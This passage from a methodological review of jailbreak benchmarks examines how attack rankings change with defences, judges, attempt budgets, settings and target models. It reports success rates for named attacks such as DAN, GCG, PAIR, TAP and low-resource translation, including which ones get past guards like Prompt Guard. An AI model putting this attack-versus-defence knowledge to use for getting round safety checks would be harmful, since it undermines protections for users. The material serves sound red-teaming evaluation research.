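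Goal prioritisation and paraphrasing change the order in nearly opposite ways. Under goal prioritisation, three of the persona templates keep at least 87% of their successes and rank second to fourth, while the two tense attacks lose most of theirs. Paraphrasing eliminates almost all of those templates' successes and leaves the tense attacks ranked highest. Across all 20 attacks, tau-b between the rankings under the two defences is 0.07. A reliable ranking from one defended system can therefore be useless for predicting the ranking on another.

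The smoothing defences use up to five times as many tokens as an undefended model, and some defences reduce answer quality by as much as 25%. Shen and colleagues conclude that no defence is best on every measure.

### What happens when attacks are chosen on undefended models

Luo and Han tested defences against five attacks, which they chose from groups of similar attacks. The table gives each attack's success rate, averaged over six undefended models. Attacks in the same group were allowed the same number of attempts.

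| Group | Attempts | Attacks and average success rate | Plain request | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes found on other models | 15 | Random search 59, DSN 55, GCG 50, AmpleGCG 44, I-GCG 31 | 30 | Random search, DSN |
| Output style | 5 | Refusal suppression 50, prefix injection 36, Wikipedia style 27 | 23 | Refusal suppression |
| Persona | 5 | Developer Mode 39, DAN 32, AIM 23 | 23 | None |
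| Disguise | 36 | SequentialBreak 93, CodeAttack 87, FlipAttack 70, MultiJail 59 | 34 | SequentialBreak |
| Written by a language model | 80 | ReNeLLM 76, PAP 52, GPTFuzzer 49, TAP 46 | 37 | ReNeLLM |

Selecting within groups keeps some variety that a plain top five would lose. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, had the second-highest overall average but was left out in favour of SequentialBreak, from the same group. The success rates behind these averages differ widely between models. The random-search prompt succeeded on every request with Llama 3 but on only 2% with Llama 2, while DSN, another suffix attack, succeeded on 30% with Llama 3 and 97% with Llama 2.

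The defence tests used Vicuna and GPT-3.5. These are the average reductions in the success rates of the five selected attacks:

| Stage | Defence and average reduction |
|---|---|
| Input screening | WildGuard 79.9%, GPT-OSS-safeguard 70.1%, Prompt Guard 2 54.0%, perplexity filter 19.2% |
| Input modification | Self-reminder 18.1%, refusal examples 12.1%, RPO 2.2%, DPP 2.1% |
| Output screening | WildGuard 70.8%, GuardReasoner 67.2%, Llama Guard 3 67.0%, YuFeng-XGuard 15.8% |

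RPO and DPP do far worse here than in their developers' tests. PandaGuard reports a similar result for RPO, which lowers the average success rate only from 12% to 11%. Neither string seems to help much against attacks that bury the request in other material.

Luo and Han recommend three combinations of defences. The strongest uses Prompt Guard and GPT-OSS-safeguard on the input, then a self-reminder, then Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on the output. It reduces attack success rates by 97.4% on average. A smaller version, without the self-reminder and with two output guards, reduces them by 94.6%. The third uses Prompt Guard and WildGuard on the input and reduces them by 86.7%. In a test on two newer models with 200 requests from HarmBench, the strongest combination reduced success rates by 100.0% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

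Reductions this large produce a floor effect. Even if all five attacks had started with a 100% success rate, a 97.4% cut would leave them averaging fewer than three successes per 100 requests.

The order of the attacks still matters for the weaker combinations, but the main results give only averages over the five attacks, so a rank correlation can't be computed. The published figures weakly suggest that some attacks get past the guards more often than others. Prompt Guard with WildGuard lets through 13.3% of successful attempts on average. If the two guards' survival shares were unrelated, the combination should let through 46.0% of 20.1%, or about 9%. The excess means that the guards tend to miss the same attacks, or at least the same prompts.

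Luo and Han admit that this selection may miss attacks that target specific defences, but argue that attacks chosen against particular defences could look cherry-picked. That argument is fair, but the other benchmarks suggest that the method can exclude an attack that is strong against a particular defence. TAP was dropped because it was the weakest of the four attacks in its group. In JailbreakRadar, it was the strongest of all 16 attacks under Prompt Guard, and Wang and colleagues also found that Prompt Guard let nearly all TAP prompts through. Luo and Han used a newer version of the classifier, which may do better. If it doesn't, their 54.0% is too favourable, and TAP was the most important attack to include.

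Leaving out the persona templates matters less than it might seem, because they scored 1% or less on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and guards like Prompt Guard detect them easily. But they succeeded on 95% to 100% of requests on Vicuna, and they were among the attacks that held up best under reminders in PandaGuard. The 18.1% for the self-reminder might have been even lower if the five attacks had included a persona template.

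### Which attacks move and under which defences

Ten attacks appear in both JailbreakRadar and PandaGuard. The two benchmarks' rankings of these attacks without defences have a tau-b of 0.31. For 15 of the 17 individual defences in the two benchmarks, tau between the defended and undefended rankings within the same benchmark is higher than this. Switching benchmarks can therefore reorder attacks more than adding a typical defence does. PAIR and TAP account for much of the difference. PAIR ranks fourth and TAP third in JailbreakRadar, where they could refine their prompts against each target model, but they rank eighth and seventh in PandaGuard.

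This difference may also explain why PAIR withstands paraphrasing much better in PandaGuard than in Zhou and colleagues' tests. It kept 7 of its 8 points of attack success in PandaGuard, but 30% or less of its success on three of the four models in the other tests. Prompts that PAIR did not pick for a particular model should lose little when reworded. PandaGuard reports whole numbers, so the share PAIR kept there could be somewhat lower, but the contrast would still be large.

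The table below summarises the rank changes in the grids that are too large to result from close scores or a floor effect.

| Attack | Keeps or improves its rank under | Falls under |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | Self-reminder, refusal examples, goal prioritisation, RPO, whole-prompt perplexity filter | Prompt Guard, Llama Guard 3, paraphrasing, semantic smoothing |
| Persona templates | Self-reminder, refusal examples, goal prioritisation | Prompt Guard, Erase-and-Check, paraphrasing, semantic smoothing |
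| GCG | Self-reminder, moderation filter | Perplexity filter, Prompt Guard |
| PAIR and TAP | Prompt Guard, Erase-and-Check, paraphrasing | No defence in either grid |
| DrAttack | Every input guard in JailbreakRadar | No defence in JailbreakRadar |
| Zulu translation | Prompt Guard, Llama Guard, Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter |
| Past and future tense | Paraphrasing, semantic smoothing | Goal prioritisation |

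Some of these attacks rise in the ranking only because the defence weakens their rivals more. Zulu prompts succeed on 30% of questions without a defence and 29% with Prompt Guard, but they move from 14th place to a tie for fifth. DrAttack also rises because it loses little under guards that stop its rivals. Its place at the top probably depends on what the guard checks, since it did badly in Wang and colleagues' tests when WildGuard or GuardReasoner checked the answers.

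The table omits random search under Erase-and-Check because JailbreakRadar and JailbreakBench report conflicting results for it. AIM only partly fits the row for persona templates because it falls from second place to sixth under goal prioritisation in PandaGuard, while the other templates rise.

Neither grid shows whether running an attack's search again, this time against the defence, would restore the attack's rank. It probably wouldn't for GPTFuzz under Prompt Guard, because Wang and colleagues ran GPTFuzz afresh against that guard and it still succeeded on only 2% of requests with Vicuna.

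## Judges, attempt budgets, settings and target models

JailbreakRadar and PandaGuard ranked the same ten attacks quite differently with no defence in place (tau-b = 0.31). The two benchmarks differ in their judges, attempt budgets, attack settings and target models, any of which can change the ranking even when the defence stays the same. A study that holds all four fixed while adding a defence avoids part of the problem, but its undefended ranking may still be specific to those choices, in which case a change from that ranking means little.

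### Three judges for the same attacks

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 AdvBench requests and no added defence. They judged the responses in three ways.

Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second judge is a fine-tuned classifier, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, which gives each response a risk score. The third is a general language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that asks whether an answer would be of any use. It first decides whether the response is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the response is, from 1 to 5. The score is

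$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

and a response succeeds if $z$ is above 0.5, which means that the two ratings must add up to at least 7.

These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over the three models:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource translation | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
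| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| In-context attack | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| Plain request | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Low-resource translation translates the request into languages with little text online, here Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani. Of the eight attacks, it ranks first with keyword matching and last with the Qwen3 judge. Tau-b between those two rankings is −0.47. The lowest tau-b for any single defence in JailbreakRadar or PandaGuard was about zero, so changing the judge reordered the attacks more than any of those defences did.

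Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's final responses to the translated prompts and found that 31 of the 50 just translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a successful attack. The Qwen3 judge follows StrongREJECT's instructions, which treat an answer with no specific help as a refusal, so it gives the same response zero. The attack also tried each request in four languages, and keyword matching counted the request as a success if any one of the responses lacked a listed phrase.

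The three judges can't be ranked from lenient to strict to correct for their differences, because the classifier doesn't consistently fall between the other two. It gave translation a 62.7% success rate but counted no DeepInception successes on any model, while the Qwen3 judge counted 56 of DeepInception's 150 cases as successes.

The persuasion attack's first place in the Qwen3 ranking is questionable. Qwen3-30B both wrote the attack's prompts and scored the responses, and on Vicuna it gave the attack the maximum score on all 50 requests. For four of those requests, every response contained a phrase from the refusal list. Those responses may have been useful answers with a disclaimer attached, but a perfect average is hard to believe from a 7-billion-parameter model.

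Nobody has checked this judge against human labels, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. They tested three small open models, ran the full experiment once and gave the attacks different numbers of attempts. The fall from 96.0% to 2.7% is too large for these limitations to explain, but the order of the four attacks between 20% and 37% in the Qwen3 column is much less certain.

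### When judge errors change the order

Nguyen and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of successes, by whatever definition the tester has in mind. The judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes (the true positive rate) and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures (the false positive rate). The measured rate is then

$$\mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

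If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on two attacks, the difference between their measured rates is

$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)$$

A judge with the same error rates for every attack narrows the measured gaps between attacks but keeps their order, as long as it accepts real successes more often than failures. Under that condition, two attacks can swap places only if the judge's error rates differ between them. As an invented example, suppose that $A$ truly succeeds on 40% of requests and $B$ on 30%, and that the judge recognises 90% of both attacks' successes. If it wrongly accepts 5% of $A$'s failures and 40% of $B$'s, it reports 39% for $A$ and 55% for $B$. A translation attack scored by keyword matching is an extreme case of $B$.

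A defence lowers $\alpha$, but it may also change the kind of response the judge has to assess. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the formula reduces to the false positive rate, so the measured ranking of attacks against a very strong defence mostly reflects how often the judge mistakes each attack's failures for successes.

Keyword matching counts confused replies as jailbreaks, so it overstates attack success against defences that garble the prompt, as it did with SmoothLLM. An attack whose damaged prompts produce confused replies will rank above one whose damaged prompts produce refusals, even if neither gets a harmful answer.

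A reminder can cause the opposite mistake if it makes the model add warnings to an answer it still gives in full, because keyword matching may find a refusal phrase in the warning and record the attack as a failure. StrongREJECT instructs its judge to ignore disclaimers outside creative writing. The reminder would therefore look more effective under keyword matching than under StrongREJECT, particularly against attacks that don't forbid warnings.

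Whether a shortened answer counts as a success depends on the threshold. Suppose an answer gets 4 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, for a score of 0.75. If a defence then makes the model answer in two sentences and specificity drops to 2, the score falls to exactly 0.5 and the answer no longer counts. Keyword matching would still count it. The lower score may well be fair, since a vague answer is less useful to the attacker. But attacks whose answers were only just specific enough will lose more successes than attacks whose answers were more detailed, and a judge that checks only for refusals would not detect this difference.

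The size of these effects in practice is unclear, because Nguyen and colleagues tested no defences. They asked three small models to rate the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. Padding an answer without adding information raised the average rating with two of the models and lowered it with the third, in each case by less than 0.3 points. Inserting reasoning errors lowered it by 1.1 to 4.5 points. This suggests that length alone matters less than lost content, though rating ordinary answers is a different task from judging jailbreaks.

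A direct way to check a judge is to have people label a sample of responses from each attack, with and without the defence. The sample should include many failed attempts, because the judge's false positive rate matters most when successes are rare.

### How many attempts an attack gets

If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

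$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p=0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 400, even though the attack itself has not improved.

Papers calculate success rates from attempts in several ways. Suppose an attack gets five responses to each of 100 requests. All five responses are harmful for 10 requests, exactly one is harmful for 40, and none are harmful for 50.

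| Way of counting | Rate |
|---|---|
| Average over all 500 responses | 18% |
| A separate scorer picks one response per request, and the judge checks only that one | 10% to 50%, depending on the scorer |
| A request counts if the judge accepts any of its five responses | 50% |

Papers report all three as the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the second and third with the rate for a single response, using 100 requests from the MaliciousInstruct set. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. As the temperature rose, the single-response rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the chances of success on individual requests became far more varied. At a low temperature, a request tends to succeed nearly always or nearly never, so repeating it gains little. At a higher temperature, more requests have a moderate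 chance of success, so repeated attempts succeed on more of them.

Even when two attacks get the same number of attempts per request, their ranking can depend on that number. Suppose one attack always works on 40% of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of working on each attempt at any request. With one attempt, the first leads by 40% to 10%. With five they are about level, at 40% and 41%, and with ten the second leads by 65% to 40%.

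Nguyen and colleagues found such a reversal on Vicuna, with the Qwen3 judge. In the main test, DeepInception got one response per request. Rewriting, which has the target model rephrase the request repeatedly, got five separate searches of up to five rounds each. Rewriting led by 64% to 32%. When they gave DeepInception five responses and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%.

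The four results can also be combined in the two ways that the researchers did not emphasise:

| | Rewriting, one search (16%) | Rewriting, five searches (64%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception, one response (32%) | DeepInception leads by 16 points | Rewriting leads by 32 points |
| DeepInception, five responses (66%) | DeepInception leads by 50 points | DeepInception leads by 2 points |

Rewriting is clearly ahead only when it has five searches and DeepInception has one response. With five of each, their scores differ by one request out of 50. Five independent searches that each succeeded on 16% of requests would have a combined success rate of about 58%, close to the 64% that rewriting scored in the main test, so most of its original success could come from the number of searches. But even with five of each, rewriting uses the target model more, because the model also writes and checks its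 revisions. Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the whole reversal to the number of responses.

The researchers also sent Llama 2 the plain requests repeatedly, with no attack. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% with every judge. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% with keyword matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the responses and, using an informal standard, estimated the success rate at about 42%.

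The 50% is higher than the success rate of any of the eight attacks on Llama 2 under the Qwen3 judge, where the best was DeepInception at 30%. If every request were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 0.7% per response would be enough to produce the 50%, and a test with one response for each of 50 requests would usually find no successes. This is a good reason to give the plain request as many attempts as the attack, as Luo and Han did within each of their groups. Some of the 50% may still be judge error, because false successes accumulate over repeated responses as they do in a worst-case score over many attacks.

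The number of attempts also affects how well an attack seems to withstand a defence. Suppose attack $A$ gets one attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while attack $B$ gets 50 independent attempts that each succeed 4% of the time, and a defence divides every attempt's chance of success by ten. $A$'s success rate falls from 90% to 9%, while $B$'s chance of succeeding at least once falls from about 87% to about 18%, so the defence reverses their ranking.

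| | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, one attempt | 90% | 9% |
| $B$, 50 attempts | 87% | 18% |

$B$ overtakes $A$ even though the defence treats every attempt identically, whichever attack makes it. A survival share therefore depends on the attempt budget as well as the attack. PAIR and TAP make many attempts, which may explain some of their apparent resilience, at least in tests where they search again with the defence in place.

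### Success over many settings

An attack's name usually covers a family of procedures. PAIR, for example, lets the user choose the model that writes the prompts, that model's instructions, the number of rounds and the number of parallel searches. Papers tend to report the best settings, and later papers compare a new attack with each older attack under only one group of settings.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose to publish the results for every setting tested, along with two summary measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure compares the best setting with the average one:

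$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

It is 0 if all settings do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many succeeds. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds.

One study tested two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on the same 100 HarmBench requests with the same judge. It ran PAIR with every combination of three sets of instructions and one, two or three rounds. Bijection learning teaches the model a made-up code through examples in the prompt, then sends the request in that code. For this attack, the study varied the number of examples and the number of letters the code leaves unchanged.

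| Model and attack | Settings | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B: PAIR | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Mistral-7B: bijection | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B: PAIR | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B: bijection | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: bijection | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, bijection learning ranks first by the success rate of its best setting and by Union Coverage. PAIR ranks first by mean success rate across the grid of settings, and a setting picked at random is much more likely to succeed with PAIR than with bijection learning. On Qwen3-0.6B, PAIR ranks first on all three measures.

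The mean has a weakness too, because it depends on which settings the researchers put in the grid. Adding a few settings that rarely work lowers the mean and raises VSM without changing the attack. The choice of settings matters in the bijection grid, where the best setting on Mistral-7B leaves all 26 letters unchanged and so, by the paper's own definition, encodes nothing. The 30 settings that do encode something average 6%, and the best reaches 28%. With only those settings, PAIR would lead by a wide margin on that model too.

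Union Coverage partly reflects the number of attempts. For bijection learning, it compares up to 36 tries per request with one try at the best setting. Maple and colleagues take the gap as evidence that different settings succeed on different requests, but extra tries could also produce a gap by chance. If the 36 settings had succeeded independently on Llama-3.1-8B, at the rates in the published grid, they would have covered about 64% of requests. They covered 43%, so their successes overlapped more than chance would predict. For PAIR on Mistral-7B with three rounds, the three sets of instructions covered 88%, compared with about 93% if they had been independent. A fairer comparison would run the best setting as many times as there are settings in the grid.

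Maple and colleagues argue that the best rate is worth reporting but does not show how typical the result is or how many more requests would succeed under other settings. This is their answer to the objection that the best rate is the right one to publish because it shows what an attacker can do. Their proposal also takes little extra work, because researchers usually have the data already. The evidence so far comes from two attacks on three small open models.

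An attack's best setting may differ between the undefended model and a defended one. If it does, and a tester picks the setting on the undefended model and keeps it fixed, the attack falls in the ranking for much the same reason as it does with reused prompts.

An attack's success rate can depend as much on its code as on its settings. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, built a system in which language-model agents turn jailbreak papers into working programs. For five attacks, they compared versions built from the paper alone with versions that also drew on the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. Using the code raised GTA, which sets the request in game-theory scenarios, by 48.6 points to 100%. It raised EquaCode, which presents the request as equations and code, by only 5.3 points to 96%, so EquaCode must have been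 far ahead without it. The versions differed mainly in defaults and formatting that the papers left out.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a general test for such comparisons. They start with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better concerns a wider group of patients and assumes that three-year survival is a sensible measure of "better". If the trial had compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, even a very large sample would not have made the comparison valid.

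An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of something else, a probability of success that the researchers ought to define first. Chouldechova and colleagues define it by three things: what really counts as a success, which population of harmful requests the test stands for, and the conditions of the attack, such as its resources and access to the model. Two measured rates can support a claim about which attack is better if they meet two conditions:

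- *Conceptual coherence*: the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing.
- *Measurement validity*: each measured rate is an accurate estimate of its own probability.

Comparing DeepInception with one response to rewriting with up to 25 fails the first condition, unless someone has a reason to care about exactly those budgets. Scoring translation by keyword matching fails the second if success means a useful harmful answer. Error bars don't address either problem, since both would remain with a million requests.

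A coherent ranking doesn't always require the same number of attempts for every attack. A tester might instead give each attack one hour of computing or a fixed sum of money, so that attacks that use less per attempt get more attempts. This ranks attacks by what an attacker with those resources could achieve. The tester has to choose the limit beforehand and apply it to every attack.

When attack rankings are compared with and without a defence, the attempt budget and the definition of success should be the same in both, and the judge should be about as accurate on the defended system's responses as on the undefended system's. Judge accuracy is the hardest of these to check, because studies rarely report it separately for each attack and defence.

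Chouldechova and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions for a meaningful comparison. A study that fails one may still rank attacks correctly, by luck or because the gap between them is very large. DeepInception's 50-point lead in the second Vicuna test, for example, probably reflects differences between the two attacks themselves as well as between their budgets.

### Target models as defences

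An "undefended" model still has its safety training, so switching target models changes the defence even if the tester adds nothing. In Nguyen and colleagues' results with the Qwen3 judge, rewriting and AutoDAN tie for second on Vicuna, at 64%, but neither ever succeeds on Llama 2. Tau-b between the attack rankings is −0.24 for Llama 2 and Vicuna, 0.15 for Vicuna and Qwen3, and 0.49 for Llama 2 and Qwen3. These values are rough because there are 50 requests and many low scores, but they are no higher than the values for many added defences.

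Fang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, testing 30 attacks on ten models with AdvBench requests and using GPT-4o as the only judge. Success rates varied widely between models. Every attack succeeded on GPT-3.5-Turbo for at least half the requests. The average success rate on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was 9%, and half the attacks never succeeded on it.

Some individual success rates are very high even where the average is low. Mousetrap, an attack that has the model reconstruct the request through a series of steps, succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B. JAIL-CON-CIT, which mixes the words of the request with those of a second task, succeeded 0% of the time on the same model and 94% on GPT-5.1. The published averages imply that Mousetrap succeeded at most about 71% of the time on GPT-5.1. The two attacks therefore rank in opposite order on the two models, with a gap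 of 82 points on GPT-OSS-120B and at least about 23 on GPT-5.1.

Fang and colleagues also compare attacks that refine their prompts using the target's responses with attacks that generate many random versions of a prompt and keep one that works.

| | Refine using responses | Draw random versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 26.8% | 50.9% |

They suggest that feedback is more useful with some models than with others. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the random group has only five attacks and two of them are versions of JAIL-CON, which scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three average about 23%, slightly below the attacks that use feedback, so the reversal on GPT-5.1 is mostly due to JAIL-CON.

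The differences by type of disguise are larger. Attacks that present the request as code, a database query or a similar formal document averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. The group has only three attacks, but with an average that low, all three must have scored very low on GPT-OSS-120B. It was the most successful group over all ten models, at 66.0%, so a tester who relied on the overall ranking would have started with the wrong attacks for GPT-OSS-120B.

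Fang and colleagues ran each attack at the budget its own paper used. This is faithful to the originals but leaves the budgets unequal, and PAIR and GTA used far more tokens per request than ReNeLLM or EquaCode. The reproduced rates were also an average of 5.7 points above or below the published ones, so the order of attacks within a few points of each other is uncertain. Both problems matter much less when comparing one attack across models, because the program and its settings stay the same.

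Models differ in capability as well as safety training. An encoded request may fail on a weak model only because the model can't read it. Testing one model before and after safety training would separate the effect of the training from that of capability, but neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues did this.

### A baseline for every attacked request

One way to see what an attack adds is to send each request plainly as well. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, do this for eight open-weight models. MLCommons is an industry consortium that maintains a separate safety benchmark, AILuminate, and the jailbreak benchmark applies the same standard of harm. It uses 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and sends each one both plainly and after a jailbreak has transformed it. The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

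$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

where NVR is the share of responses that don't violate the standard. The violating share rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, which gives a gap of 7.57 points. Over the three smaller models the gap averaged about 21 points. Three of the five larger ones had negative gaps, so the attacks did worse than asking plainly. These models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have misread the responses.

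Subtracting the baseline greatly changes how the hazards compare. Plain requests about violent crime produced violations 1.56% of the time, the lowest rate of the 11 hazards, and plain requests for sexual content 20.31%, the highest. Under attack, the rates were similar, at 16.67% and 17.67%. The attacks therefore raised the rate for violent crime by about 15 percentage points, while the rate for sexual content was about 3 points lower under attack than for plain requests.

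The benchmark grades systems and does not rank individual attacks. Each system's grade depends on its violation rate relative to that of a fixed reference system. MLCommons reports the gap separately because a system that already answers many harmful requests when asked plainly can have a small gap and still be unsafe. To stop developers from training against the test, MLCommons keeps the names of the attacks secret and publishes their results only by category, averaged over all the systems. Role-play and templates have the highest average, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas, which put the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Four other categories, including encoding and direct instructions to ignore the rules, average between 12.0% and 14.9%.

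Those averages can't show whether the attacks rank in the same order on every system, and MLCommons doesn't publish the breakdown that would. All eight systems were models without added guards. The method would work on a system with guards, so a future version could measure how a defence changes the gap, but showing how the defence changes the ranking would require results for each attack.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the order of attacks on one system if they all use the same requests, because it lowers each rate by the same amount. It does help if attacks use different requests, because an attack with an easy list would lose more from the subtraction. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, three of the nine attacks had their own lists.

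Pairing doesn't remove judge error either. On 859 responses with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the acceptable responses. If those rates applied equally to every attack, a true difference of 10 points between two attacks would appear as about 4.6. The same rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because they would produce an overall violation rate of at least 37.9%, and the reported rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than most. They came from only 15 requests, and one person labelled nearly all of them.

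The MLCommons benchmark uses a fixed reference system to correct for errors that all systems share, but its documentation notes that errors may vary between attacks. MLCommons left one whole category of attack out of the results because of problems with judging one of the 12 attacks. Judging errors could also affect the overall gap of 7.57 points. If the judge wrongly flags responses to attacks more often than responses to plain prompts, part of the gap comes from those errors, and a difference of about eight points between the two error rates would be enough to produce all of it.
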